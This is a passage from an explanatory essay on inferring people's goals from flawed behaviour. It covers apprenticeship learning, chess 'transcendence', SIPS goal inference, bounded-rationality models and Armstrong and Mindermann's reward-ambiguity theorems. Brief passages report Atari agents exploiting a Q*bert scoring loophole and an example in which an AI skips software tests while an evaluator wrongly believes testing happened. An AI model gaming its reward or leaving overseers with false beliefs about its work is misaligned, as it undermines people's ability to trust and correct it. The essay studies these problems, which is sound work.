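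Later work still relies on simulated demonstrators. In *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026), the poor demonstrations come from an agent at an early stage of training on the true reward. The rationale is that experts make mistakes but still do better than random. The paper also reports that a rival method struggled because it assumes most demonstrations are optimal, and at least half of those in the experiments were not. An agent that has not finished training may fail in quite different ways from a person who can't see four steps ahead, so these experiments give little direct evidence about human limits.

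### Knowing which outcomes are good

A designer may know which things are good and which are bad for a person without knowing how much the person values each one. Someone in a car would presumably rather arrive sooner and not hit anything, however they weigh the two. Syed and Schapire's *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* showed how a learner can use this knowledge to outperform the expert it watches.

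They were responding to an earlier method by Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng, which also treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features. That method looks for a policy whose feature totals match the expert's. If the totals match, the rewards match too, whatever the weights are, so the learner does about as well as the expert, even when the expert does badly.

Syed and Schapire instead describe the problem as a game between two players. The learner chooses a policy, and an opponent then chooses the weights that make the learner look as bad as possible compared with the expert. The opponent may not use negative weights, because the designer has already defined each feature so that more of it is better. The learner's best guaranteed lead over the expert is called the value of the game, written v\*:

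v\* = max over policies of min over weights of (learner's reward − expert's reward).

The value is never below zero, because for any fixed weights some policy is at least as good as the expert's, and by a standard theorem about games of this kind, the order in which the two players move doesn't change the value. The algorithm approximates the best policy in rounds. In each round it finds the best policy for the current weights, then shifts weight towards the features on which that policy does worst relative to the expert. The final policy is a random mixture of the policies from all the rounds. With enough demonstrations and rounds, it earns at least the expert's reward plus v\*, minus a small error.

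The learner's lead over the expert is positive when some policy has more of every good feature than the expert does. For example, a learner can beat a driver who takes a slow and dangerous road when a faster and safer one exists, without any theory of why the driver chose it. The method also works with no expert, in which case it finds the policy that does best under the worst possible feature weights. So the improvement comes only partly from watching the expert, and the rest comes from what the designer knew beforehand.

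The signs are less useful when an improvement in one feature costs something in another. Both prizes at the fork are good, but a learner that goes right more often than the person gets less of the left prize, and an opponent can put all the weight on the left prize. A learner that goes left more often has the same problem with the right prize. The value of the game is therefore zero, and the best the learner can do is go right exactly as often as the short-sighted person does. To improve on the person, it would have to know how much they value the far prize, which their choices at this fork don't reveal.

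### Averaging over many people

Different people make different mistakes, and a system that learns from all of them can avoid many of their individual mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) tested this with chess in *Transcendence*. They trained language-model-style systems to predict the next move in games from the online chess site Lichess. Each system saw only games by players rated below some limit, and was not given the players' ratings.

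Such a system's play depends on a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move as often as it predicts people would. As the temperature approaches zero, it nearly always plays the move it predicts is most likely, which amounts to a majority vote among the players it learned from. Zhang and colleagues proved that if every player contributes equally in every position, the system cannot beat the best player in its data at a temperature of 1. Its average result is then the average of the players' results, which can't exceed the best player's.

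At a temperature of 0.001, however, the systems trained on games by players rated under 1000 and under 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions. A weak player may play reasonably until a serious blunder, and if different players blunder in different places, a vote among them removes the blunders.

The system trained on players rated under 1500 didn't surpass them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles a noisy player rated 1500, but a player rated 1500 does not resemble a noisy player rated 2000. Their evidence is that moves in the same position varied less in the data with higher rating limits. They also say their results show only the removal of errors, and offer no evidence that a model can find solutions a human expert could not.

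*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (Abreu, Zhang et al., 2025) extends the idea to three ways a model can surpass the people in its training data. The paper tests these with simulated experts who write about a network of fictional facts, so the researchers know exactly what each expert gets right.

In what Abreu and colleagues call denoising, every expert covers the same subjects and makes independent errors. With 100 experts who each knew only 20% of the facts, the model answered over 80% of the questions correctly, because wrong answers scatter across many alternatives while the correct answer recurs. But Abreu and colleagues note that in reality people who know little about a subject often share the same misconceptions, so choosing the most common answer can't always help.

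In selection, the model relies on the people who know the subject. This requires experts to write more about what they know than about what they don't, as when lawyers comment on legal questions more than other people do. With enough such experts, the model could reach high accuracy even if each one knew only a small part of the facts. In generalisation, the model combines facts that no single expert knew together. For instance, one expert may know which country a person was born in, and another may know that country's capital.

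Neither a vote nor a combination of this kind corrects a limit that everyone shares. If everyone who passes the first fork looks only two steps ahead, the majority goes left however many people there are. If some people see the whole path, the vote leads to the better prize only when they make up at least about 48% of the crowd. A learner could rely on the far-sighted minority instead, but it would need some sign of who they are, such as how often they walk the path. Using that sign would also mean modelling people's limits, though in a much simpler way than modelling how they plan.

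### Judging results instead of producing them

Shah points out that a system trained on people's evaluations of situations could outperform them if they are better at recognising good situations than at bringing them about. This seems plausible for many tasks. Brown and colleagues mention people who can do a task but struggle to demonstrate it through a robot's controls, and others who lack the precision, timing or physical ability to do it at all. Many of them could presumably still tell a good result from a bad one.

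The T-REX experiments give some evidence on this. Brown and colleagues showed online workers pairs of videos of the partly trained agents playing Atari games, asked which performance was better, and used the most common of six answers as the label for each pair. The labels agreed with the true scores between 59% and 88% of the time, depending on the game. T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five of eight games, but it scored almost nothing in Enduro, the game with the least accurate labels.

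But the workers were judging someone else's play. The experiment doesn't show that people who play badly can reliably judge their own results, or that they would judge well in domains harder than Atari games.

Judgements also don't guarantee an improvement over a strong demonstrator. The T-REX paper compares its method with a system by Borja Ibarz and colleagues, which learned from demonstrations and from 3,400 comparisons generated from the true scores during training. That system had far better demonstrations than T-REX did, but it beat the best of them in only three of nine games. In Beam Rider it scored 4,100, against a demonstration score of 19,844. The theorem would lead one to expect this, because a strong demonstrator leaves little shortfall to exploit.

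Another difficulty is that people may judge plans less accurately than outcomes. The short-sighted person at the fork can rank two finished walks correctly. But if we describe the walks in advance and ask which plan they prefer, they still don't look far enough ahead and nearly always choose left. Judging helps only if the person can see the consequences, which in a computer game arrive within minutes.

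In Christiano's examples of designing a city or setting policy, the outcomes may take decades to appear. The judge would then have to imagine them, with the same limits of planning and attention as the person who drew up the plan. A system could show the judge simulations of the results, but somebody would have to decide which consequences to simulate, and that choice depends on what the judge cares about and is likely to miss.

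### Goals that people can state and check

The clearest cases of systems outperforming people involve goals the system does not have to infer. AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 chess program, trained by playing against itself and surpassed earlier engines. The rules of chess define winning, so it did not need to model why human players lose.

In 2026 the most striking examples are in mathematics. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026) reports that by July AI systems had already made significant autonomous contributions to research, including on the unit distance problem in geometry. In September Epoch AI released a harder and more systematic test, described in Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Thomas Bloom chose its 68 problems for their interest and difficulty from 652 open ones on a website of questions associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. To solve one, a system must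 prove or disprove the conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

Each system had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had the highest reported score, 3%, or about two of the 68 problems. No mathematician had solved any of these problems by August 2026, and Epoch AI (2026) notes that the training data of every model it tested ended before the first solution appeared. The system therefore cannot have copied a person's solution. By 29 October, solutions existed for 17 of the problems, including those that people found without AI.

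A system can outperform people at writing Lean proofs without modelling human limits, because the goal is exact and the check is reliable. In the theorem's terms, the reward error is zero, and the system only has to find a policy that achieves the goal. A failed attempt wastes only time and money because Lean rejects wrong proofs, whereas no comparable check exists for a city plan.

These results show that a system can exceed human performance at some things without modelling human limits. They don't settle the cases Christiano and Shah had in mind, where the system has to infer the goal. Lean can check whether a proof is correct, but not whether the theorem was worth proving. That judgement comes from people, even in mathematics. Epoch AI relied on Bloom's choice of problems, and on an editorial board of mathematicians for its separate collection of open problems.

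A goal that someone can check may also differ from the one they intended. The Q\*bert score is fully checkable, and the agents that exploited the loophole did very well on it, but they would not have satisfied a player who wanted to see the game played well. The more precisely a system optimises the stated goal, the more any difference from the intended one matters.

Asking people to state their goals often works, and when it does, it is much simpler than inferring them. In Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' puzzle, the player could have said that they wanted the blue gem, and anyone could have checked whether they got it. But a helper who only watches has to infer from the player's failure which gem they wanted.

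## How does a model of limits reveal goals that people fail to reach?

Once the player in the puzzle has spent their only key on the wrong door, they can no longer get the blue gem, so the outcome doesn't show that they wanted it. A helper that knows how the player plans can still infer this by working out which goal would lead someone who plans that way to make this mistake.

A learner that models human limits uses the same Bayesian calculation as a noisy-rational learner. It changes only the assumed planner, so that the probability of each action depends on what the person could foresee.

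### The fork with a two-step planner

Suppose the learner correctly models the person at the fork as looking only two steps ahead and choosing with β = 1. The person's chance of turning left at the first fork doesn't depend on the far prize's value, so a left turn leaves the learner's probability that the prize is worth 10 at 50%.

At the second fork the person can see the uncertain prize. They turn right with probability 0.999 if it is worth 10 and 0.119 if it is worth 1, so after one right turn

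P(worth 10 | right) = 0.999 ÷ (0.999 + 0.119) ≈ 0.89.

The table compares the two learners as they watch the same person. Each figure is the learner's probability that the prize is worth 10.

| What the learners have seen so far | Learner that assumes the person sees the whole path | Learner that knows the person looks two steps ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 50% |
| One left turn at the first fork | 0.1% | 50% |
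| The same, then one right turn at the second fork | 0.9% | 89% |
| The same, then another right turn at the second fork | 7% | 98.6% |
| The same, then another left turn at the first fork | under 0.01% | 98.6% |

The learner with the correct model goes right at the first fork and gets 10 on every visit, while the person averages 3.33.

The same learner also does well if the prize is worth only 1. The person then goes left on 88% of visits to the second fork, and seeing one left turn there lowers the learner's probability that the prize is worth 10 to 0.1%. The learner then goes left at the first fork and earns 3 per visit, slightly more than the person's 2.91. About one time in eight, the first turn it sees at the second fork will be a mistaken right turn, and it will pursue the poor prize for a while. The person's next left turn there lowers the probability to 0.9%.

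The limits model alone doesn't supply any evidence about the far prize. If the person only ever passed the first fork, the probability would still be 50% after a thousand visits, and the learner's choice there would depend entirely on its prior. The evidence comes from the second fork, where the person can see far enough for their choice to depend on what they want. We could have told a simpler learner to ignore the first fork, but a learner that models the person's planning horizon can work out which forks to ignore, including ones nobody has examined.

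### Inferring a goal from a failed plan

The two-step planner is crude because it ignores anything beyond its horizon. People who can't plan the whole way to a goal usually have some idea of where it lies, in which case even a failed attempt is evidence about the goal. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues built Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), a method that uses this evidence.

Their simulated player plans with a version of A\* search, a standard algorithm that examines the most promising situations first. A situation's promise depends on the number of steps needed to reach it and an estimate of the steps remaining. In the gem puzzle, the estimate can be the distance to the gem, ignoring locked doors. The player is more likely to examine promising situations, following an exponential formula like the one in noisy rationality, and stops searching when its search budget runs out. In the main experiments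 the average budget was 38 situations. Such a player heads towards the gem they want and may not discover that they needed another key until they reach the second door.

SIPS runs this model in reverse while it watches:

1. It draws a set of hypotheses, each consisting of a possible goal and a plan that is empty at first. The main experiments used ten hypotheses per goal.
2. At each moment it checks whether the plan in each hypothesis already covers that moment. If so, the hypothetical player carries on with the plan. If not, SIPS draws a new search budget and extends the plan.
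3. It raises the weight of hypotheses that predicted what the player has just done and lowers the weight of the others.
4. When a few hypotheses hold most of the weight, it drops unlikely ones and copies likely ones. It can also bring back a discarded goal, or revise a plan from around the point where the prediction went wrong.
5. The total weight of the hypotheses that share a goal is the probability of that goal.

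The hypothetical players in SIPS plan as they go, so it doesn't need a complete plan for every possible goal before it starts. It also models people as following a plan once they have made one, so a few moves can be strong evidence of their goal.

In the failed attempt on the blue gem, the player walks past the door to the red gem, and SIPS rules out red as the goal. The player then ignores the two keys at the bottom and goes to the first of the blue gem's doors. SIPS infers that the goal is blue and keeps that answer after the player has used up the key. A player who wanted the blue gem but planned only part of the way would make these same moves.

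A noisy-rational learner got the same case wrong. It favoured the red gem, which the player could have reached sooner, and its probabilities stopped changing after the failure because no route led to any gem. Another method, plan recognition as planning, assumes that people can always still reach their goal. After the failure, it rated all three gems equally likely.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also asked eight people to guess the player's goal in ten attempts, six of which were inefficient or failed. SIPS's probabilities correlated at 0.89 with the average human guess, compared with 0.51 for the noisy-rational learner. In one attempt, the player walks back to fetch a second key. People and SIPS both inferred from this that the player probably wanted the blue gem after all. The noisy-rational learner still gave the yellow gem a higher probability, because it treats walking back as probably a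 random mistake.

The larger comparison used simulated agents in four tasks. Some agents acted optimally, and the others used the planning model that SIPS assumes. The table shows how often each method ranked the true goal first when the agent was halfway through.

| Task | Possible goals | SIPS | Noisy-rational learner | Noisy-rational learner that knew the routes in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
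| Taxi (drive a passenger to a destination) | 3 | 56% | 42% | 44% |
| Gem puzzle | 3 | 74% | 33% | 60% |
| Block Words (stack lettered blocks to spell a word) | 5 | 84% | 49% | 80% |
| Intrusion Detection (attack computer servers) | 20 | 87% | 5% | 100% |

The ordinary noisy-rational learner did badly largely because its calculations did not converge in the bigger tasks, so its results are weak evidence against its assumption that people plan well. The table's last column shows a version that avoids this problem by using information no real observer would have. By three-quarters of the way through, that version was ahead of SIPS in all four tasks. The table is therefore better evidence that SIPS is practical than that its model of people is right. In the gem puzzle, SIPS took an average of 0.86 seconds per step, against 154 seconds for the ordinary noisy-rational learner.

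SIPS also did fairly well with real people. Five volunteers made 30 attempts each, and three-quarters of the way through an attempt, SIPS ranked the true goal first 79% of the time in the gem puzzle and 73% of the time in Block Words. But SIPS only identified the goals and did not act to reach them, so these experiments don't show a system outperforming anyone.

### Mistaken goals, plans and actions

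Planning is only one of the places where people go wrong. If someone steps out of the house and turns straight back for their keys, that could be a slip. If they get as far as the bus stop before turning back, they more likely failed to plan. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, extend the SIPS model to cover several kinds of mistake:

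- **Mistaken goals.** At each step there is a small chance that the person confuses their goal with a similar one, or recovers from an earlier confusion. For example, someone who wants to spell "pear" with blocks may start to spell "paer".
- **Mistaken plans.** The person searches with a limited budget, as in SIPS, and may bury a block that they will need later.
- **Mistaken actions.** With some probability, which the researchers fitted at 5%, the person does something other than what they planned, such as dropping a block in the wrong place.

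To test the model, the researchers designed 16 sequences of moves for the gem puzzle and 16 for Block Words. Some were optimal and the rest contained particular kinds of mistakes. They showed these as animations to people recruited online, who chose the most likely goal or goals at various points and earned more money for accurate guesses. After exclusions, they analysed data from 18 participants for the gem puzzle and 27 for Block Words.

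The full model's probabilities correlated with the average human judgement at 0.87 in the gem puzzle and 0.86 in Block Words, and no other model matched the judgements better overall. The noisy-rational model failed on some of the players' mistakes. When a player unlocked the first door to the red gem with a key they needed elsewhere, people immediately saw that the player wanted the red gem, but the noisy-rational model lowered its probability because the gem was now out of reach. When the blocks spelled "paer", people guessed "pear", but the noisy-rational model gave "reap" a higher probability because it takes fewer moves to spell.

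The full model did not always perform best. In the gem puzzle, models that included only mistaken actions did slightly better on the sequences where the player took a few false steps. The noisy-rational model also did well on the planning mistakes in Block Words, probably because the player only had to undo one or two moves, and mistakes that short look like random slips. Modeling planning in detail matters most when a bad plan continues for a while or can't be undone.

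Participants didn't need to know what had gone wrong to tell what the player was trying to do. When asked afterwards about the last two sequences they had watched, they noticed 81% of the mistakes in the gem puzzle and 70% in Block Words, but correctly identified the mistaken actions only 20% of the time.

The observers in this study were real people, and the model explained their judgements but did not outperform them. Agreement with human judges also does not guarantee accuracy, since people could share a wrong idea of how others fail. But an assistant that recognised goals only as well as an ordinary observer could still be useful, because it might be much better at reaching those goals than the person who has them.

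### Estimating how far someone thinks

The learner at the fork was given the number of steps the person looks ahead, which was two. With real people, the learner would have to estimate this number, which varies from person to person. *Modeling Boundedly Rational Agents with Latent Inference Budgets* (Jacob, Gupta and Andreas, 2023) treats the amount of thinking someone does before acting as an unknown to infer from their behaviour.

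In one example, a person in a maze chooses an orange star over a blue one. When the route to the orange star is harder to find but no longer, the same person goes for the blue star. Noisy rationality can't explain the change, because the value of each route is the same in both mazes. Limited search can explain it, since the person may still prefer the orange star but fail to find the route. An assistant that knew this could offer a hint at the start.

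Testing every possible amount of thinking would normally be slow. Jacob and colleagues avoid this by using planning methods that can stop at any point and still give an answer, such as a search that looks one step further each time. When the learner calculates what someone would do after 20 steps of search, it also finds what they would do after each of the first 19. It then looks for the mixture of amounts of thinking that best explains what a person or group did.

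They tested this in three settings. In simulated mazes with five exits, the method predicted an agent's next move 44% of the time, against 20% for a noisy-rational model, and it recovered the agents' search depths almost perfectly. But the agents followed the same kind of limited search that the method assumes. The noisy-rational model was also a weak baseline, since guessing randomly among four directions would be right at least 20% of the time.

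The other two settings used records of real people. In one, a speaker described one of three colours so that a listener could pick it out. Calling a colour "purple" works unless another one is also purple, and then a speaker who thinks about the listener might say "blue" instead. The budget was the number of rounds of such reasoning. The method inferred that the least successful pairs described colours literally, while the better ones sometimes took the listener into account. When the researchers grouped players by skill, it was barely more accurate than the noise-based model, identifying the speaker's colour 84.0% of the time compared with 83.9%. It was slightly less accurate when they grouped games by difficulty.

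The third setting was chess, where the goal is known and the method has to infer only how deeply players think. It predicted 44.2% of players' moves, compared with 43.8% for the best established approach and 42.1% for a model that imitated people. It inferred larger thinking budgets for stronger players, for those facing stronger opponents, and in games with more time per move.

On human data, the models improved prediction by less than one percentage point. The more useful result is that the estimated budgets reflect something real about the players, because a learner could use a player's budget to judge which consequences they probably missed. Jacob and colleagues did not use the budgets this way, since they built their models to predict how people play and did not try to make them play better.

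### When people misunderstand the situation

Someone may plan well but fail because they misunderstand how things work. A driver who underestimates how far a car slides on ice brakes too late, and an observer who assumed the driver understood ice might conclude they wanted to skid. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, infer what a person believes about the effects of their actions, then use those beliefs to work out the person's goal.

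In their method, the learner first watches someone do tasks whose goals it already knows, and looks for rules of the world under which the person's actions would be close to optimal. It still uses noisy rationality, but applies the formula to the world as the person imagines it. It then keeps those imagined rules fixed while it infers the person's intentions in new tasks.

A single known task would not be enough to infer a person's beliefs, because if they always head for the same target, a learner could explain any action by supposing they believe every button leads straight there. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks with different goals, or assume that the person's beliefs are fairly close to reality. In a simulated navigation task, ordinary IRL failed to learn the right rewards from users who misunderstood the controls, but their two-stage method succeeded. A version that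 tried to learn the beliefs and the rewards at the same time did much worse.

They also ran a study with 12 people who played Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Most found it very hard. They played as if they underestimated gravity, and the method inferred that their actions would have made sense in a slower version of the game. The assistant took each key press, worked out where the player expected the craft to go next, and fired whichever thruster would come closest to producing that movement in the real game. It did this without being told where the player wanted to land.

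With the assistant, players landed successfully significantly more often and crashed significantly less. They also made 84 actions per minute instead of 18, which helped them keep the craft steady. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement with "My intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25. Even without help, they had rated their understanding of the task at 6.42, so they knew what they were trying to do but could not make the controls do it.

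Of the studies in this section, this is the clearest case of real people doing better because a system modelled their mistakes. But the improvement is in how a person and a system perform together, in a game of quick reactions where the player's intended next position is only a moment away. Inferring what someone wants over years is a very different task. Reddy and colleagues also point out that they could not check the inferred beliefs directly, because nobody knows what rules the players had in mind.

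A cognitive limit can give someone a wrong picture of the world. Reddy and colleagues suggest that people who know the real rules may still plan with simpler ones because the real ones take too much computation. Forgetting has a similar effect. In November 2025, Zhu and colleagues modelled someone who remembers only part of what they have seen and acts sensibly on that part.

Their test is a T-shaped maze. The user looks at an object in a room at the bottom, walks up, and has to choose the arm that contains the same object. At every step, each memory of the object has a fixed probability of vanishing, called the decay rate. A simulated user with perfect memory glances at the object and goes straight to the correct arm. At a decay rate of 40%, the user looks for longer before setting off, and at 70% they sometimes walk up, forget, and go back to check. With no memory, they guess without looking.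 A learner with no model of memory could easily misread the trips back as a sign that the user likes the room.

The learner in this study is given the goal and infers the user's decay rate. It considers a range of rates and, for each one, a set of guesses about what the user remembers now. It then gives more weight to those that make the user's next move likely. Over 100 steps, its average error fell to less than 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 90% of the improvement came in the first 45 steps. Different rates could look alike early on, so for a user whose true rate was 0.4, its estimate wavered for a time between 0.4 and 0.6.

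Zhu and colleagues then used these estimates in an assistant that could remind users of what they had seen or tell them where to go. It learned to leave users with good memories alone and to give direct instructions to those who would immediately forget a reminder. The model assumed that users always believed a reminder. All the users were simulated, so the results don't show how a real forgetful person would respond or whether they would do better.

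People who judge AI systems can also be wrong about what they are judging. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes that a learner should model what evaluators believe an AI system did, and use that to interpret their feedback. Suppose an evaluator approves a piece of software because they wrongly believe the system tested it. A learner that ignores this belief will conclude that skipping tests is acceptable, while one that models it will conclude that the evaluator wanted the tests. The proposal is theoretical and has not been demonstrated with real evaluators.

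### Why mistakes can be informative

Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found in *Human irrationality* that a learner can often infer more from an irrational person than from a perfectly rational one, provided it knows exactly how the person is irrational.

A variation on the fork shows why. Suppose the learner knows that the far prize is worth 10 and wants to find out whether the near prize, one step to the left, is worth 3 or nothing. Someone who sees the whole path goes right more than 99.9% of the time in either case, so after watching five right turns the learner still gives each possibility a probability of about 50%. The person who looks only two steps ahead goes left 95% of the time if the near prize is worth 3, and half the time if it is worth nothing, because they then see no reason to prefer either direction. If the learner watches this person go left five times, it can be 96% sure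 that the near prize is worth 3.

The rational person's choice shows only that they prefer the far prize to the near one. The short-sighted person ignores the far prize, so their choice depends on the near one and doesn't show how they feel about the far one.

Random slips can be informative for a similar reason. Someone who always picks the better option will choose a prize worth 3 every time, whether the alternative is worth 1 or 2. At β = 1, a noisy chooser picks it 88% of the time when the alternative is worth 1 and 73% when it is worth 2, so with enough observations a learner can tell how much they like the alternative. Chan and colleagues prove that in some situations a rational person's behaviour reveals nothing about their reward function, while a noisy-rational person's behaviour identifies it completely.

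They then tested how common this is with simulated people. A perfect planner values each situation by adding the immediate reward of the best action to the value of what is likely to follow. Chan and colleagues changed one part of this calculation at a time to produce eight kinds of irrationality, including optimism, short-sightedness, loss aversion and an exaggerated sense of control over chance events. They gave the learner the correct model of each person and up to 30 of their actions in 20 small random environments with 64 possible reward functions. For every kind of irrationality except loss aversion, at least one strength of the bias let the learner infer rewards better than it could from a perfectly rational person. Many other strengths made inference worse, especially at the extremes.

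In a driving simulation, the learner had to work out which of four reward functions a driver had. The functions differed partly in how much the driver cared about speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged into traffic in much the same way whatever their reward function, so the learner did almost no better than guessing. Some drivers who planned only three steps ahead tried to overtake by going off the road, but only if they cared enough about speed. In these cases the learner typically gave the true reward function a probability of about 50%, compared with 25% from guessing.

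These benefits disappear if the learner has the wrong model. When it assumed that people with systematic biases were noisily rational, its inferences were often worse than its prior. A single left turn at the first fork misled the learner that assumed noisy rationality in the same way.

Chan and colleagues also found that a rough model may be enough to avoid the worst errors. In many cases, a learner that assumed the right kind of bias but the wrong strength did much better than one that assumed noisy rationality. Even confusing two kinds of short-sightedness, a fixed horizon and a steep discount on later rewards, was better than not modelling short-sightedness at all. But the learner needed a precise model to learn more from an irrational person than from a rational one.

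All of these people were simulated, because researchers need to know the true reward function to score an inference, and nobody can look up a real person's. The researchers also chose each simulated person's bias and could tell the learner what it was. With a real person, the learner may have to infer the bias from the same behaviour that it uses to infer the goal.

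## Can behaviour show which choices are mistakes?

Most of the learners that did well in the last section knew in advance what kind of limit the person had. A learner that doesn't know this has to infer the person's goals and their limits together.

### Inferring the goal and the limit together

The fork example makes it look possible to tell from behaviour which choices are mistakes. Suppose the learner doesn't know whether the person sees the whole path or only two steps ahead. It assigns equal probability to each possibility, and to each of the two possible values of the uncertain prize. It then sees the person turn left once at the first fork, where the uncertain prize is four steps away, and right once at the second, where the prize is two steps away.

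| Hypothesis | Probability of left at the first fork | Probability of right at the second fork | Learner's probability for the hypothesis afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees two steps, prize worth 10 | 0.953 | 0.999 | 81.3% |
| Sees two steps, prize worth 1 | 0.953 | 0.119 | 9.7% |
| Sees the whole path, prize worth 10 | 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.1% |
| Sees the whole path, prize worth 1 | 0.881 | 0.119 | 9.0% |

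Adding up the rows shows that the learner is now 91% sure that the person is short-sighted and 81% sure that the prize is worth 10. If the person makes the same two choices again, these figures rise to 99% and 97%. A human observer might likewise reason that someone who ignores this prize at the first fork, but walks past a nearer one to get it at the second, probably didn't see it at the first.

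But the learner could only choose between the planners on its list. We can add a planner that favours the worst option, choosing with probability proportional to exp(−β × value), and pair it with negated prizes, so that the near prize is worth −3 to the person and the uncertain one −10 or −1. The two minus signs cancel. At the first fork, a short-sighted person of this kind sees −3 on the left and 0 on the right, and goes left with probability exp(3) ÷ (exp(3) + exp(0)) = 0.953, exactly as before. The probabilities at every other fork are also unchanged, so no amount of data can separate the two explanations, and a learner that initially assigns them equal probability will always do so.

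This leaves the learner with no basis for choosing a direction at the first fork. If the person likes the prizes, going right is worth about 8.3 on average and going left is worth 3. If the signs are reversed, the values are about −8.3 and −3. If the two cases are equally likely, both directions have an expected value of zero.

We would dismiss the second explanation because people don't generally seek out what they like least, but we don't learn that from the person's choices at the forks.

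### Many explanations for one policy

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that this problem is general. They assume that the learner already knows the environment and the person's complete policy π, so further observation would not help. A planner p and a reward function R are "compatible" with the policy if p(R) = π. Their first theorem is that for any policy and any reward function, some planner makes the pair compatible. The proof takes one line, because a planner that returns π whatever reward function it receives meets the condition. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward function.

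Not knowing the person's planner creates a worse ambiguity than the one researchers already knew about in inverse reinforcement learning (IRL). If the person acts optimally, a learner can narrow down the reward functions by watching them in enough different environments. If the planner is unknown, watching them in more environments doesn't help, because any reward function can still be paired with a planner that produces the observed behaviour.

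The rival explanations would matter little if they all led to similar recommendations. The table applies Armstrong and Mindermann's examples to the fork. For simplicity, it leaves out random slips, so the person always turns left at the first fork and right at the second, as every row predicts.

| How the person chooses | What the person wants | What a learner would do at the first fork | What it would do at the second fork |
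|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the best option within two steps | Near prize 3, uncertain prize 10 | Right | Right |
| Makes these turns whatever the prizes are | Nothing: everything is worth 0 | No preference | No preference |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 point for each turn they make, 0 for any other | Left | Right |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 point for each turn they make, 0 for any other | Right | Left |
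| Takes the worst option within two steps | Near prize −3, uncertain prize −10 | Left | Left |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the three middle explanations degenerate. One defines the person as perfectly rational, so a learner that accepts it will copy that person. Another leads the learner to do the opposite of whatever the person does, which happens to help at the first fork but loses the person the better prize at the second.

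To measure how bad this could get, Armstrong and Mindermann use regret, which is the best possible total reward under the true reward function minus the total that the learner's policy earns. They apply an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, who studied systems that receive a corrupted reward signal. Whatever policy π the learner follows,

highest regret of π over all reward functions ≥ ½ × highest regret of any policy over all reward functions.

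Suppose a learner has to go left or right once, and each side could be worth anything from −1 to 1. If it always goes left, it may get −1 when it could have had 1, a regret of 2, which is the worst possible. Tossing a coin reduces the worst-case average regret to 1, and no other policy guarantees less. Without any assumption about how a person chooses, watching them does not improve this guarantee. The guarantee covers every conceivable reward function, so it doesn't predict how a learner would do with an ordinary person.

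### Why a preference for simple explanations doesn't help

The strange explanations in the table look contrived, so one would expect a preference for simplicity, often known as Occam's razor, to get rid of them. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that can write it out, called its Kolmogorov complexity. The argument goes as follows:

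1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. That takes one short instruction, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Anyone who has the policy can build each degenerate pair with a few short instructions, such as "give 1 point for whatever the policy does". So no degenerate pair is much more complex than the policy.
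3. The degenerate pairs are therefore about as simple as any compatible pair can be.
4. Turning the true pair into the negated one takes only two minus signs, so those two pairs are about equally complex.

The argument that a preference for simplicity would favour the degenerate pairs over the true one also requires the true pair to be clearly more complex than the policy. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this but state it as a conjecture. They define the true pair as one that fits human judgements about which behaviour is rational, and they think it would have to be very detailed. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of human limits would have to give the size of every such effect in every situation.

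Much of this detail would also have to come from outside the policy, because people disagree about what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and that people assess their own values differently depending on the order of the questions. They add that philosophers and scientists have long looked for a simple way to derive a person's true goals from their behaviour without finding one, which they consider suggestive but not conclusive.

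The negated pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. If the true pair were the simplest, its negation would still be about as simple, and a learner that accepted the negation would steer the person away from what they want most.

One weak point is that complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could invent a language in which the program for the true pair is a single character. The proofs cover only languages that can express the basic steps briefly, and nobody has settled what makes a language reasonable in general. But choosing a different language doesn't look like a promising solution, because designing one to favour the true pair would require already knowing that pair.

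Armstrong and Mindermann also checked other ways to measure simplicity. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't remove the degenerate pairs. Neither does limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward function, since each degenerate pair has one trivially simple part. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but one could then divide the possible situations into two groups and use a different degenerate pair in each.

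### What the learner has to assume

A learner therefore needs beliefs about which reward functions are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, that nobody can derive from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs normative assumptions. They see the need for them as an instance of David Hume's argument that facts about what is the case cannot imply what ought to be the case.

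We made such an assumption in the fork example when we told the learner that the near prize is worth 3. A person who sought the worst option would then rarely turn left at the first fork if they could see only the 3 on the left and nothing on the right. Suppose the learner knows that both prizes are good and starts with even odds on whether the person seeks the best or the worst. After one left turn at the first fork and one right turn at the second, it assigns an 11% probability to the person seeking the worst, and after two of each, 1.4%. So a little knowledge about what someone wants can nearly rule out the most absurd explanations.

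More sensible rival explanations are harder to exclude. For example, an impatient person might see the whole path but get no value from any prize that takes more than two steps to reach. They would go left at the first fork with probability 0.953 and right at the second with probability 0.999, just as the short-sighted person does, and the two would also match at any other fork of this kind. A good assistant would go right for the short-sighted person and left for the impatient one. Telling the learner that the near prize is worth 3 or that people seek the best option doesn't help, because both are true under either explanation.

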